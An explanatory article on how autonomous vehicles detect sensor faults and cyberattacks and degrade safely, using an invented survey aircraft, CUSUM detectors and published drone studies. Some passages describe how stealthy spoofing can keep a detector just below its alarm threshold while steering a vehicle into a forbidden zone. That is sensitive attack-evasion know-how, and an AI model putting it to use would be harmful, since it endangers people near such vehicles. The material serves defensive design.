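# Cyber self-diagnosis and graceful degradation in autonomous systems

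## How a machine finds its own faults and falls back safely

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, uncrewed boat, drone or warehouse robot, senses, decides and acts in the physical world without continuous human control. It can break down or come under cyberattack. In self-diagnosis, the system detects such a problem and judges which part is affected. Graceful degradation should follow, in which the system gives up functions in a planned order so that the safety-critical ones last longest. It then continues in a degraded mode, a predefined way of operating with fewer functions or tighter limits.

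Human operators have always done much of the work of noticing faults and compensating for them, often without a written requirement to do so. A pilot whose altimeter shows a climb while the ground is plainly getting closer stops believing the altimeter. An autonomous system may have no one in that position. Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues argue in *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that such systems are hard to make safe, and especially critical to secure, because no operator is there to compensate for a malfunction in real time. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the missing human "sanity check" among the weaknesses an enemy could exploit, and adds that testers have few proven techniques for judging self-diagnosis. It also says that without an operator, responsibility moves to the people who design,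 build and test the machine. A buyer can therefore no longer count on a skilled crew to make up for a weak design, and acquisition rules only partly solve this problem.

### Faults, errors, failures and compromises

In an invented example, an unarmed survey aircraft flies at 20 m/s along a line 100 m from a forbidden zone. It carries a satellite navigation receiver, an inertial unit (gyroscopes and accelerometers that track its motion without outside signals) and a camera that measures its motion over the ground. One computer flies the aircraft, and another runs the survey. A datalink connects the aircraft to an operator but may drop out.

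*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, combined the vocabularies of reliability engineering and security. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant, and many errors never cause a failure because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it.

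Suppose heat shifts the zero point of one gyroscope in the survey aircraft. The shifted zero point is the fault, the wrong heading in the flight computer's memory is the error, and the failure occurs when the aircraft leaves its planned line. The inertial unit has already failed by then, because it gives the flight computer wrong readings. Throughout the machine, one component's failure is a fault for the next component. An alarm that reports only a wrong heading therefore identifies one step in the sequence but not the cause.

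On these definitions an attack is also a fault, a malicious one that comes from outside. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of research on machines in which software controls physical processes, defines a fault differently, as any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal. A machine that has to choose a response needs a narrower definition than a catalogue of everything that can go wrong, because the right response to a worn part may be the wrong response to an intruder. From here on, "fault" means a defect or breakdown that nobody caused on purpose, and "compromise" means a state in which an attacker controls or has altered part of the system or the data it relies on.

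The data matter as much as the software. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Bulusu points out that satellite navigation spoofing misleads a vehicle without changing its programs, so a spoofed survey aircraft is compromised even if its software is exactly as the manufacturer shipped it. Avižienis and colleagues would look for the vulnerability, meaning the internal weakness that an outside cause needs in order to do harm. Here it is the receiver's inability to tell a genuine signal from a counterfeit.

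Some failures are much easier to diagnose than others. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a halt, in which the output stops or freezes, from an erratic failure, in which the output continues but is wrong. They also distinguish failures that raise a warning from those that do not. A camera whose picture goes black is easy to diagnose, but a spoofed receiver is harder because it keeps delivering smooth, plausible positions and raises no warning.

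### What an attacker changes

Much of the protection against breakdowns relies on backup parts being unlikely to fail at the same time. If a satellite receiver breaks down on one flight in 10,000 (an invented figure), two receivers that fail independently will both break down on one flight in 100 million, so adding the second seems well worthwhile. But a spoofing transmitter on a hill can reach both antennas at once. Both receivers then report the same false position, and comparing them reveals no fault.

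Avižienis and colleagues note that using identical copies to protect against physical faults assumes that hardware components fail independently. If every copy has the same design flaw and the same input always triggers it, protection requires copies that do the same job through separate designs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Special Publication 800-160, volume 2, 2021) includes diversity among its 14 techniques because an attacker who finds one vulnerability can otherwise use it against every copy.

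The survey aircraft already has some diversity. Its inertial unit and camera measure motion by different physics from the receiver, so a false satellite signal affects neither. But they have their own weaknesses. Bulusu describes an attack called RockDrone, in which a single tone makes the tiny mechanical parts of a drone's gyroscope resonate. The gyroscope then registers rotation that isn't happening, the error passes through the attitude estimate into the controller, and the drone becomes unstable. Diversity forces an attacker to do two or three different things at once, which is harder, though a well-equipped attacker may manage it. Separate designs can also fail in similar ways, because, as Avižienis and colleagues warn, independent faults, especially omissions, sometimes produce similar errors.

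An attacker also chooses the size and timing of the disturbance. Navigation software is designed to smooth out a certain amount of noise from each sensor. Bulusu cites attacks whose false inputs statistically resemble this expected noise, which gives a purely statistical detector little basis for detecting them. A gyroscope is as likely to drift over open fields as beside the forbidden zone, but an attacker can wait until the vehicle is near the zone.

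The largest difference between an attack and a breakdown may be that an attacker learns. NIST builds its guidance around the advanced persistent threat, an adversary with enough skill and money to pursue its aim repeatedly over a long period and adapt to the defenders' efforts. If such an adversary discovers a fixed alarm threshold, it knows how large a deviation it can cause without triggering the alarm. It can also exploit the fallback. If the survey aircraft lands at once whenever its navigation looks doubtful, a thief can bring it down just by making the navigation look doubtful. A designer who thinks only about breakdowns would have no reason to consider that case.

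### Five steps, and where they come from

A response to either kind of problem has five steps. In the survey aircraft they would go roughly like this:

1. Detect. The camera and the inertial unit report one motion over the ground and the satellite receiver reports another. Something is wrong, even if the cause is still open.
2. Diagnose. The camera and the inertial unit agree with each other, which points to the receiver as the affected part. Whether it is broken or spoofed may take longer to settle.
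3. Fall back. The flight computer stops using the receiver and turns the aircraft away from the forbidden zone on the remaining sensors.
4. Recover. Some distance away, the receiver's positions fit the other sensors again, or a restart and a check of its software bring it back to a known good state.
5. Restore permissions. The permission state is the set of actions the software may carry out at a given moment without new human approval. Flying home may be in it long before flying beside the forbidden zone is.

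Most of this sequence is decades old. Spacecraft engineers call it fault detection, isolation and recovery, and they needed it because distant spacecraft can't always wait for help from Earth. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives the example of Cassini, the probe that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent to Saturn. Its radio signal took well over an hour to reach Earth. If a valve had failed to close after a routine increase in tank pressure, the pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading reached Earth.

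The simple monitors that Morgan describes each compare a measurement with a preset threshold. Some also count consecutive out-of-bounds measurements and request a response only when the count passes a limit, so that a momentary glitch does not shut down a healthy spacecraft. The usual response to a complicated problem is safe mode, in which the spacecraft turns off everything nonessential, stops the commands it was executing, turns to an orientation that keeps it from overheating or freezing, and re-establishes radio contact.

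NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), which describes JPL practice on Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini, limits onboard software to problems that ground control could not practically respond to or that need action within two weeks. The software must bring the spacecraft to a safe state in which it still accepts commands, and hold that state, typically for two weeks. Ground control then diagnoses the problem and returns the spacecraft to normal operation. If a fault response has stopped a non-critical sequence of commands, the software must not resume it on its own, which is an early form of the separate decision about permissions.

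The one large exception to this practice is a critical event such as orbit insertion, when completing the event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety, because a probe that enters safe mode at that moment flies past its planet. No single action is safe at every point of a mission. Cutting an aircraft's motor, for example, is more dangerous at 100 m than on the runway.

Some of the conditions that made this scheme work in deep space do not apply to the survey aircraft. A spacecraft can coast for two weeks while engineers on Earth read its data, but the aircraft covers 1,000 m in 50 s. The aircraft could also be attacked, and NASA did not require fault protection to cover sabotage. Its minimum requirement was to handle one fault at a time, assuming that each arrived only after the response to the last had finished. Morgan adds that the software treats further alarms during a response as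 symptoms of the original fault. These simplifications were sensible for a probe near Saturn, but an attacker could jam the survey aircraft's datalink, wait for the response to begin and then start spoofing. A design based on the old assumptions would treat the spoofing as a symptom of the jamming. The Laboratory had also seen numerous supposedly redundant systems fail to switch to the backup when the primary path stopped working, even without an attack.

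The NIST guide sets four goals for systems that face an adversary: to anticipate trouble by staying prepared for it, to withstand it by continuing essential functions, to recover by restoring functions during and after it, and to adapt by changing functions or their supporting systems as the technology, operating conditions or threats change. The guide assumes that an attacker will get in and stay for a long time, which leads to two conclusions that were unnecessary in spacecraft practice.

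According to NIST, withstanding an attack does not depend on detecting it. Essential functions should continue even if the attack goes unnoticed or the defenders mistake it for user error. For the survey aircraft, this is a reason to keep the flight computer separate from the mission computer, which limits what an intruder in the mission software can reach even when no alarm sounds. During recovery, the hard question is how far to trust functions and data that have just been restored. An attacker can use the confusion of a recovery to establish a new foothold, so a restart that clears an alarm is weak evidence that the attacker has gone.

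NIST wrote its goals for organisations with staff and did not specify who should anticipate attacks and recover from them. *Set of ACR development guidelines* (Ali and Fransen, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, applies the same four goals to systems that humans do not control directly. Ali and Fransen argue that attacks increasingly run at machine speed while the response still mostly runs at human speed. They also insist that the protective subsystem be resilient, a requirement that Avižienis and colleagues had already placed on every mechanism for tolerating faults. For example, a monitor that runs only on the survey aircraft's mission computer stops being useful once an attacker controls that computer.

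### The time budget

Detection, decision and response must all fit within the time budget, which is the time between the start of a problem and the harm it would cause. NASA's *HR-37* requires space systems to be able to isolate and recover from faults that would otherwise end in catastrophe, though NASA acknowledges that some of these faults will progress too quickly to be detected or isolated. Where recovery is impossible, isolating the fault has to be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Under the accompanying guidance, designers should set time limits for detection, isolation and recovery according to the phase of the mission. For life-critical functions on crewed spacecraft, the suggested limit for isolation is under a second.

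For the survey aircraft the budget is a matter of simple arithmetic. The aircraft is flying parallel to the edge of the forbidden zone when a spoofer starts to shift its reported position away from the zone at 2 m/s. The autopilot corrects for a drift that is not happening and so steers the real aircraft towards the zone at 2 m/s. On the operator's map the aircraft stays on its line, while its true track bends from that line by less than six degrees. At 2 m/s the 100 m margin lasts 50 s. Switching to the degraded mode takes 2 s and turning away takes 8 s, and the calculation cautiously assumes that the drift continues until the turn is complete. That leaves 40 s for detection, including whatever diagnosis the choice of fallback needs:

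time for detection = distance ÷ drift rate − switching time − turning time

40 s = 100 m ÷ 2 m/s − 2 s − 8 s

If the spoofer shifts the position at 0.5 m/s, the margin lasts 200 s, which leaves 190 s for detection. The table adds two faster attacks and the position error that has built up when the detection time runs out.

| Drift rate | Time until the aircraft reaches the zone | Time left for detection | Position error at that point |
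|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 200 s | 190 s | 95 m |
| 2 m/s | 50 s | 40 s | 80 m |
| 5 m/s | 20 s | 10 s | 50 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 s | 0 s | 0 m |

At 10 m/s the response alone takes all the available time, so even a perfect detector cannot prevent the crossing. A broken control surface that turned the aircraft straight at the zone would be worse, because at 20 m/s the aircraft covers the 100 m in 5 s, half the time needed to switch and turn. Such cases need a remedy outside the detector. Moving the survey line out to 200 m raises the time for detection at 2 m/s from 40 s to 90 s and requires only a slightly different flight plan. A quicker turn also helps, but it can save at most the 8 s the turn now takes.

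A monitor that checks once a second and waits for ten bad readings in a row, as the spacecraft counters do, uses at least 10 s of the 40 s budget to avoid false alarms. An operator who needs 45 s to look at the data and respond is too late at 2 m/s but has ample time at 0.5 m/s, provided the datalink is up.

The time limit is harder to define when an intruder is already inside the software. NIST notes that attackers have stayed in systems undetected for months or years, and malicious code could sit in the survey aircraft through a hundred uneventful flights. The 50 s start only when that code begins to push the aircraft off its line. Software checks before take-off and during quiet parts of the flight do not have to meet that limit.

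The slow attack gives the aircraft more time, 190 s, but is harder to detect. The camera and the inertial unit measure motion, and a false drift of 0.5 m/s stands out from their ordinary noise only a quarter as clearly as one of 2 m/s. Their own small errors also add up over three minutes, and could cause part of a growing disagreement with the receiver.

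## Detecting false sensor readings from the physics of the vehicle

An attacker who controls the signal reaching a satellite receiver can make it report any position, but the aircraft still has to obey the laws of motion. The aircraft cannot jump 50 m sideways in a second, and it has to bank before it turns. A false reading will therefore often conflict with the commands the aircraft has just carried out, or with what its other sensors measure. Akowuah and Kong call such a constraint a physical invariant, a property that always holds because the vehicle's state changes according to physical laws. Software can check these constraints in flight, often with only the sensors the vehicle already carries.

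### Predicting the next reading

The check starts from a motion model, a set of equations that takes the vehicle's present state and the latest commands to its motors or control surfaces and gives its state a moment later. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, give a minimal example for a vehicle that reads its position every tenth of a second:

next position = position + 0.1 × speed

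next speed = speed + 0.1 × acceleration

If a vehicle is at 50 m and moving at 20 m/s, its position reading 0.1 s later should be 52 m. Predicting a quadcopter's readings takes 12 equations, which track its position, speed, tilt and rotation in three dimensions. The equations are the same for every quadcopter, but the mass, arm length and propeller thrust differ between designs. To find these values, engineers fly the quadcopter, record its commands and sensor readings, and use a program to find the values that make the equations best fit the recorded data.

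Subtracting the prediction from the actual reading gives the residual:

r_k = reading at step k − prediction for step k

In a healthy vehicle, the residual fluctuates around zero because sensors are noisy, gusts push the vehicle, and the model is incomplete. A false signal or a broken sensor moves the residual away from zero.

The prediction must not depend too heavily on the sensor being tested. Many vehicles use a Kalman filter, a program that corrects the model's forecast with each new reading. If the error in the receiver's reported position grows slightly every second, the filter accepts part of the error, the next prediction starts from a partly false position, and the residual stays small. A prediction from sensors that work by different physics doesn't have this problem.

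Sideways speed is a convenient quantity to compare in the survey aircraft. During the 2 m/s attack, the autopilot keeps the reported position on the planned line, so the receiver reports no sideways motion. The camera and the inertial unit measure 2 m/s towards the forbidden zone. If motion away from the zone counts as positive, the prediction from these sensors is −2 m/s, the receiver's reading is 0 and the residual is +2 m/s. This example assumes that the aircraft computes one residual a second and that the residual's noise has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so about two-thirds of healthy residuals lie between −1 and +1 m/s.

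### One large residual or many small ones

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a limit. With a limit of 4.3 m/s, noise alone would trigger it about once every 33 hours. The 2 m/s attack triggers it only when noise adds the remaining 2.3 m/s, which takes 93 s on average, longer than the 40 s allowed for detecting that attack. Detecting the 0.5 m/s attack takes nearly four hours on average.

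A test of this kind discards most of the evidence. An attack pushes the residual the same way every second, while noise pushes it both ways and largely cancels out. The cumulative-sum rule, often shortened to CUSUM, adds the residuals up:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + r_k − b), with an alarm when S_k exceeds h

The detector subtracts the allowance b every second, so the sum tends to fall when nothing is wrong. The threshold h sets how much evidence an alarm requires. At each step, the detector keeps the larger of zero and the new total. Otherwise, the sum could fall far below zero during a long normal flight, and a later attack would take longer to detect.

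With b = 1 and h = 5, residuals of 0.4, −0.7 and 1.2 in the three seconds before an attack give sums of 0, 0 and 0.2. Once the attack starts, residuals of 2.6, 1.5, 3.1 and 1.8 raise the sum to 1.8, 2.3, 4.4 and 5.2. The alarm sounds after four seconds of the attack, when the sum exceeds h, although no single residual comes near 4.3.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average wait for an alarm. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent from one second to the next,

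average wait ≈ (e^(−2dH) + 2dH − 1) ÷ 2d²

where d is the average residual minus b, and H is h + 1.166. With no attack, d is −1 and H is 6.166, which gives about 113,000 s, or one false alarm every 31 hours. A 2 m/s shift makes d equal to +1, and the wait falls to about 6 s. Adding the 10 s for switching and turning, the aircraft has drifted about 32 m of its 100 m margin by the time it has turned away.

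The 0.5 m/s shift is smaller than the allowance, so the sum still tends to fall, only more slowly, and it triggers an alarm only if a run of noise also happens to push it up. The average wait for an alarm is about 940 s, but the aircraft reaches the zone after 200 s. These waits are roughly exponentially distributed, so the chance of detecting the slow attack within the 190 s budget is about 1 − e^(−190/940), or 18%.

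Engineers usually set the allowance b to half the smallest shift they want to catch, so b = 1 suits a shift of 2 m/s. For a shift of 0.5 m/s, b = 0.25 works better, but h then has to rise to 18 to keep false alarms about as rare as before.

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay at 2 m/s | Delay at 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s caught within 190 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any residual above 4.3 m/s | 33 h | 93 s | 3.8 h | 1% |
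| b = 1, h = 5 | 31 h | 6 s | 940 s | 18% |
| b = 1, h = 7 | 1,700 h | 8 s | 7,000 s | 3% |
| b = 0.25, h = 18 | 32 h | 11 s | 69 s | over 98% |

In theory, the settings in the last row solve the problem of the slow attack and take only five seconds longer to detect the fast one. But they rely on the residual averaging exactly zero when nothing is wrong. Suppose the camera is slightly out of alignment and adds a constant 0.25 m/s to the residual. This uses up the small allowance before any attack begins, and false alarms occur about every six minutes. With b = 1 and h = 5, the same misalignment causes one every two and a half hours, which is still bad but much better. A designer who wants to catch slower attacks therefore needs better-calibrated sensors, because lowering the allowance alone leads to more false alarms.

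Bulusu notes that real noise rarely follows the bell curve the formula assumes, and that a vehicle's behaviour changes with wear, payload and battery level. Errors that persist from one second to the next degrade a cumulative rule the most, because it cannot distinguish them from a shift. The figures in the table are therefore best treated as upper limits on performance until counts from recorded flights can replace them.

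Quinonez and colleagues add up the absolute values of the residuals, so one sum detects errors in either direction. Healthy residuals in the survey aircraft average 0.8 m/s in absolute value, so with b = 1 and h = 5 this method would raise a false alarm a few times an hour and would need a larger allowance. Two signed sums, one for each direction, would raise a false alarm about once every 16 hours, twice as often as a single signed sum. A single signed sum is enough for the forbidden zone, which is on one side of the line.

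### Why most alarms are false

The survey aircraft raises one false alarm in 31 hours, and attacks are rarer than that, so most of its alarms are false. Suppose that it meets one attack per 1,000 flight hours, an invented figure that would be high in most places. In those 1,000 hours it would raise about 32 false alarms and, if it detects the attack, one true alarm, so about 3% of its alarms would be real. For the slow attack, which the aircraft catches in time less than one time in five, the share drops to about 0.6%.

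A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day would raise about 25 false alarms daily. An operator who has investigated thirty alarms and found nothing will probably not hurry over the next. A better detector does not necessarily solve this base-rate problem, because the share of alarms that are false depends as much on how rare attacks are as on how good the detector is.

When a machine responds to alarms on its own, the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If the survey aircraft flies home at every alarm, and flights last an hour, it abandons about one flight in 31, which many owners could accept. If it lands in the nearest field instead, it makes about 32 unplanned landings for every attack, and the landings may well do more harm than the attacks. Minor, reversible responses can therefore use a sensitive alarm threshold, but drastic ones need a stricter threshold.

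Raising h from 5 to 7 is worthwhile if only fast attacks matter. False alarms fall to about one every 1,700 hours, roughly 63% of alarms are real, and detecting the 2 m/s shift takes 2 s longer. The change mainly hurts detection of the slow attack, whose chance of being caught in time drops from 18% to 3%. A supplier who quotes only the detection rate for large, sudden attacks can make this change without the buyer noticing the loss.

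### Tests on drones and cars

The first broad test on vehicles appeared almost completely successful. In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted linear motion models to 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, including quadcopters, a six-rotor aircraft and ground rovers. Four of the vehicles were real and the rest were simulated. The models described both the vehicle and its controller, so they could predict how the vehicle would respond to a command such as a 30-degree turn. Software inside the control loop squared the difference between the predicted and measured values, averaged it over a window of 0.5 to 4.7 s, depending on the vehicle, and raised an alarm if the average passed a threshold. It reset the total to zero at the end of each window.

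The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle. In 20 further missions per vehicle, it detected every attack, on average 0.2 s after the attack began. The checks added less than 2.3% to the running time of the control program. In separate trials with real vehicles, the monitor took 0.1 s to detect false readings from a quadcopter's inertial sensors and 0.6 s to detect satellite spoofing of a rover. The slowest detection took 1.1 s, when Choi and colleagues changed a control setting in the quadcopter and its flight deteriorated gradually.

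These results hold for crude attacks. Choi and colleagues inserted the false values in software, and in a test of different attack strengths, even the mildest random setting gave the controller roll angles that were wrong by up to 36 degrees in either direction. They assumed that the attacker did not know the vehicle's internal workings or its mission. Zero false alarms in 220 missions is still compatible with a true rate of about one false alarm in every 70 missions.

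They pointed out that an attacker who imitated the vehicle's own behaviour might escape detection, but they expected this to be difficult because the attacker would have to know the physics, the control settings and the planned route. As an extra safeguard, they suggested that the vehicle occasionally switch to different control settings and make a few manoeuvres. An attacker who did not know the new settings would probably produce the wrong readings.

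Within a year, others had shown that imitation was practical. In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) attacked simulated vehicles running the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, and a real drone and rover, while a detector based on control models checked for anomalies. The detector missed the stealthy attacks, which could make a vehicle crash or end up far from its target. Their longer study, *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), reached the same conclusion.

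If the window is fixed, such an attacker can introduce almost as much error as the detector allows in one window, wait for the reset and do it again. In the algorithm of Choi and colleagues, the reset also copies the vehicle's reported state into the model, so any false displacement that has built up by then becomes part of the starting point for the next prediction.

Quinonez and colleagues addressed this weakness in *SAVIOR* by replacing the linear model with the 12 equations described above and the windowed average with a cumulative sum, which never resets on a schedule. They ran the monitor on an Intel Aero drone, on a small car that followed a painted line by camera, and in simulation. It took 0.2 s to detect satellite spoofing of the drone and 0.1 s to detect a false camera image that displaced the car's line by half a metre. The monitor used about 5% of the drone's processor time and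 2% of the car's.

*SAVIOR* caught nearly every attack that added a constant false offset to the drone's gyroscope readings, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. The earlier method of Choi and colleagues, as Quinonez and colleagues configured it for the comparison, had a false-alarm rate of about 40% when set to catch nearly all of these attacks. It probably did worse than in its flawless 2018 tests because the offsets were smaller and required a much tighter threshold. Researchers presenting a new method also have little reason to tune its rival well. The 2% rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. If 2% of one-minute flights produced a false alarm, there would be one every 50 minutes of flying, but if 2% of once-a-second checks did, there would be 72 an hour. The average time between false alarms is more useful to a buyer, and Quinonez and colleagues use it when they compare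 the two methods under stealthy attack.

That comparison used a worst-case attacker, who knows the model, the threshold and the current value of the sum, and always injects the largest error that will not trigger the alarm. In a simulated 20 s attack on the altitude reading, the drone with the older detector crashed, while the drone with *SAVIOR* lost a little height and climbed back when the attack ended. Neither detector raised an alarm, but *SAVIOR* limited the attacker to smaller errors.

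An attacker can still steer the survey aircraft into the forbidden zone without raising an alarm. Under the rule with b = 1 and h = 5, the best hidden attack raises the sum to 5 as quickly as possible and then holds it there. This takes a residual of 6 m/s for one second, or a few smaller ones in a row, followed by a constant 1 m/s. The aircraft reaches the zone after about 95 s. With b = 0.25 and h = 18, the attacker can hold only 0.25 m/s, and reaching the zone takes nearly five and a half minutes. Someone spoofing the signal from a hill would find this attack hard to carry out, because they cannot see the camera's measurements each second and have to leave a margin for noise. Malicious code inside the flight computer could read those measurements directly.

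Wind is the other weak point of *SAVIOR*. Its model doesn't include wind, so in a sudden gust the vehicle's motion doesn't match what the model predicts from the commands. In simulation, gusts caused false alarms, and adding a wind sensor prevented them. Choi and colleagues had found only small errors in simulated winds up to 25 m/s, but their detector was loose enough to miss small attacks. Quinonez and colleagues had no significant wind on the days they flew the real drone, so their outdoor flights didn't test how *SAVIOR* handles it.

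*PID-Piper* (2021), by Dash and colleagues, then combined detection with a response. It runs a second controller, trained by machine learning, alongside the vehicle's normal one. The second controller monitors the first and takes over during an attack. In tests on six vehicles, three of them real, 83% of missions succeeded despite attacks. That figure measures mission completion, which is closer to what an owner cares about than an alarm rate, but it is not comparable with the detection rates of 2018 and 2020.

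More recent work covers the whole vehicle rather than a single sensor. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) draws on 121 papers about attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones to trace how an error travels from a sensor through positioning and planning to the controls. A false reading matters only if it survives sensor fusion, the step that combines several sensors into one estimate, and then changes what the vehicle does. Many attacks that succeed against a component do not change the vehicle's behaviour. For example, it remains difficult to create a false obstacle within 5 m of a car by shining a laser into a modern lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light).

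The same survey also gives examples in which later processing makes an attack worse. A false vehicle is easier to create at medium range, and if it persists and appears to move, the car's software will predict its path. The predicted path can bring it close enough to make the car brake hard, even though each reading may look reasonable. Zhang, Luo and colleagues identify 12 attack routes that earlier work had overlooked, all of which exploit such interactions between parts. A residual on one sensor may therefore miss an attack whose effect grows later in the chain, and it may also raise an alarm over an error that fusion would have removed. This is a reason to place some of the checks on the combined estimate and on the vehicle's planned motion.

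Keeping the model accurate takes continuing work. Choi and colleagues found that a model fitted to one quadcopter under one control program predicted the same aircraft poorly under another. Bulusu describes how a change of payload alters a drone's resistance to rotation, which can make it unstable if the control settings stay the same. The same change would make the motion model wrong. Each software update or new camera mount on the survey aircraft may require new calibration flights, unless the designers have prepared a model for each configuration in advance, as Choi and colleagues suggest.

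### Attacks that leave no residual

More accurate models and less noisy sensors make attacks easier to detect, but some attacks would escape detection even with a perfect model and noiseless sensors. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2013) defines an attack as undetectable if the sensors give exactly the readings that the system could have produced without any attack from a different starting state. A monitor that relies on those readings cannot raise an alarm for the attack without also raising a false alarm when the system started from that other state and is not under attack.

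For linear systems, this becomes a condition that an engineer can check. If y(x, a) denotes the readings over time from starting state x under attack a, the attack is undetectable when another starting state x′ would give the same readings with no attack, so that y(x, a) = y(x′, 0). Because the system is linear, subtracting gives y(x − x′, a) = 0. An undetectable attack therefore exists if some combination of a starting state and an attack input produces motion inside the system while every sensor reads zero. An attacker who knows the system's equations can use such motion, and adding a sensor that responds to it makes the attack detectable.

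Suppose the spoofer is already active when the survey aircraft's monitor starts, so the receiver's position is wrong by a constant 100 m from the first reading. The camera and the inertial unit measure only movement, and the receiver reports every movement correctly, so all three agree throughout the flight. The readings are the same as those of an aircraft that had started 100 m away. The residual stays at zero as the autopilot flies the survey line along the edge of the forbidden zone. No setting of b and h would detect the error, but comparing the first reading with a surveyed launch point would, as would a landmark that the camera can recognise in flight.

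A different limit applies to working out which sensors to trust once the aircraft has detected that something is wrong. *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2014) shows that the true state cannot in general be recovered if the attacker has corrupted half or more of the sensors. For example, two of four position sensors might put the aircraft on its line while the other two put it 80 m closer to the zone. The aircraft is near the zone if the attacker controls the first pair and on its line if the attacker controls the second. The four readings are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart, however long the aircraft collects data.

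The general condition for withstanding q corrupted sensors is that any two different states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. This is stricter than requiring a simple majority of uncorrupted sensors. The survey aircraft has three sources for sideways motion (the receiver, the camera and the inertial unit), so it can tolerate one corrupted source. For absolute position it has only the receiver, so two positions 100 m apart differ in the reading of just one sensor, and the aircraft can tolerate no corruption. A buyer therefore needs to know how many sensors independently measure each quantity that matters for safety, because the total number on a specification sheet can be misleading.

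This limit has an exception. If the designers can guarantee that an attacker cannot reach one particular sensor, its reading breaks the tie. Detection also requires fewer sensors than recovery. Two sensors that disagree are enough to show that one of them is wrong, but a third is needed to show which. Quinonez and colleagues accept a similar limit. They exclude simultaneous attacks on every sensor and actuator because their method needs at least one uncompromised combination to detect attacks on the rest.

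### Reading damage from slow recovery

All the methods so far need a model or a second sensor to show what the reading should have been. Damage can make the model wrong just when the vehicle most needs it. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (PNAS, July 2026), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Wageningen University tested a warning that uses no motion model.

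They borrowed the idea from ecology, where researchers use it to look for signs that a lake or a forest is close to collapse. A stable system recovers quickly from small disturbances. As it approaches instability it recovers more slowly, an effect called critical slowing down, and this shows in its ordinary fluctuations. In a simple model,

x_(k+1) = a × x_k + new disturbance

the number a is the fraction of a disturbance that is left one step later. When a is 0.5, about 3% remains after five steps. At 0.95, 77% remains. Each value then closely resembles the one before it, and the correlation between neighbouring values, called lag-1 autocorrelation, approaches 1.

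Van Beers and colleagues measured this correlation in the rotor speeds of a small autonomous quadcopter with damaged propellers. Rotor speed reflects both what the controller commands and how the aircraft responds, so it should show when the two are no longer working well together. They took 500 readings a second, removed slow trends, and computed the correlation over a moving window of 0.6 s. The quadcopter consistently lost control at about 30% blade damage, so they flew it with 0, 10 and 15% damage to one propeller at a time. The 247 completed flights lasted about a minute each and included hovering, circles and sharper manoeuvres, some of them in the wind of a large fan.

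The correlation rose with damage. A value from a flight with 10% damage exceeded one from an undamaged flight 59% of the time, and with 15% damage it did so 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The statistical evidence for the trend is strong at both levels, but the effect at 10% is much too weak to justify rejecting a propeller after one flight. The effect at 15% is more useful, but at that level the quadcopter was already losing control occasionally in demanding manoeuvres. These figures may understate the effect, because the analysis pooled the damaged rotor with three healthy ones and included only flights that ended without a crash.

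The measure also detected problems that nobody had introduced. Damage to a rear propeller raised the correlation more than damage to a front one, probably because the battery sat towards the rear and made those rotors work harder. Damage on the left had a somewhat larger effect at 15%, and the rear left motor turned out to run 5 °C hotter than the others, which a model built from the design drawings would not have shown.

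Wind also raised the correlation, so 10% damage was hard to distinguish from the effect of gusts, though 15% damage could still be distinguished. A high value doesn't identify the cause or show how close the aircraft is to the point where it can't recover. It is meaningful only when compared with values from the same aircraft in good condition, and if that aircraft was close to instability from the start, the warning may come too late. Van Beers and colleagues calculated the values after the flights. For the survey aircraft, the most realistic early use would be to check the values between flights and inspect a propeller or motor if they are high.

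In a companion study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) tried to give a warning in the last second before a crash. They applied the same correlation to recordings of 91 losses of control in four other quadcopters. In 83 of these, a violent spin had made the controller unstable. The other eight were flyaways, in which a quadcopter climbs out of control. Their program measures recent correlations over windows of different lengths and compares them with those of normal flight and those expected near instability. When the correlations over short windows begin to resemble those expected near instability, the program estimates how soon the correlation over the longest window will too.

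On one quadcopter the program gave warning in all 34 losses of control. It performed almost as well when its designers replaced the data from real losses with an assumption that the correlation would lie between 0.9 and 1, which is a considerable advantage because it avoids crashing aircraft to train the detector. Without retuning its thresholds, the program also detected all eight flyaways on two quadcopters with different controllers. On another machine it detected 48 of 49 losses with one premature alarm, while the best of four neural networks gave six premature alarms. The longest warning was 0.9 s, and the average on that machine was 0.44 s.

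A flight controller that runs thousands of times a second can do a lot in 0.44 s, but the survey aircraft needs 2 s to switch to its degraded mode. The program gave false alarms on 5 of the 31 flights without a loss of control, although the only false alarm on the outdoor quadcopter followed rotor oscillations that deserved attention. At that rate, an aircraft that lost control once in 1,000 flights would receive about 160 false warnings for each true one. The method cannot forecast collisions or sudden breakages, because no slowing down precedes them.

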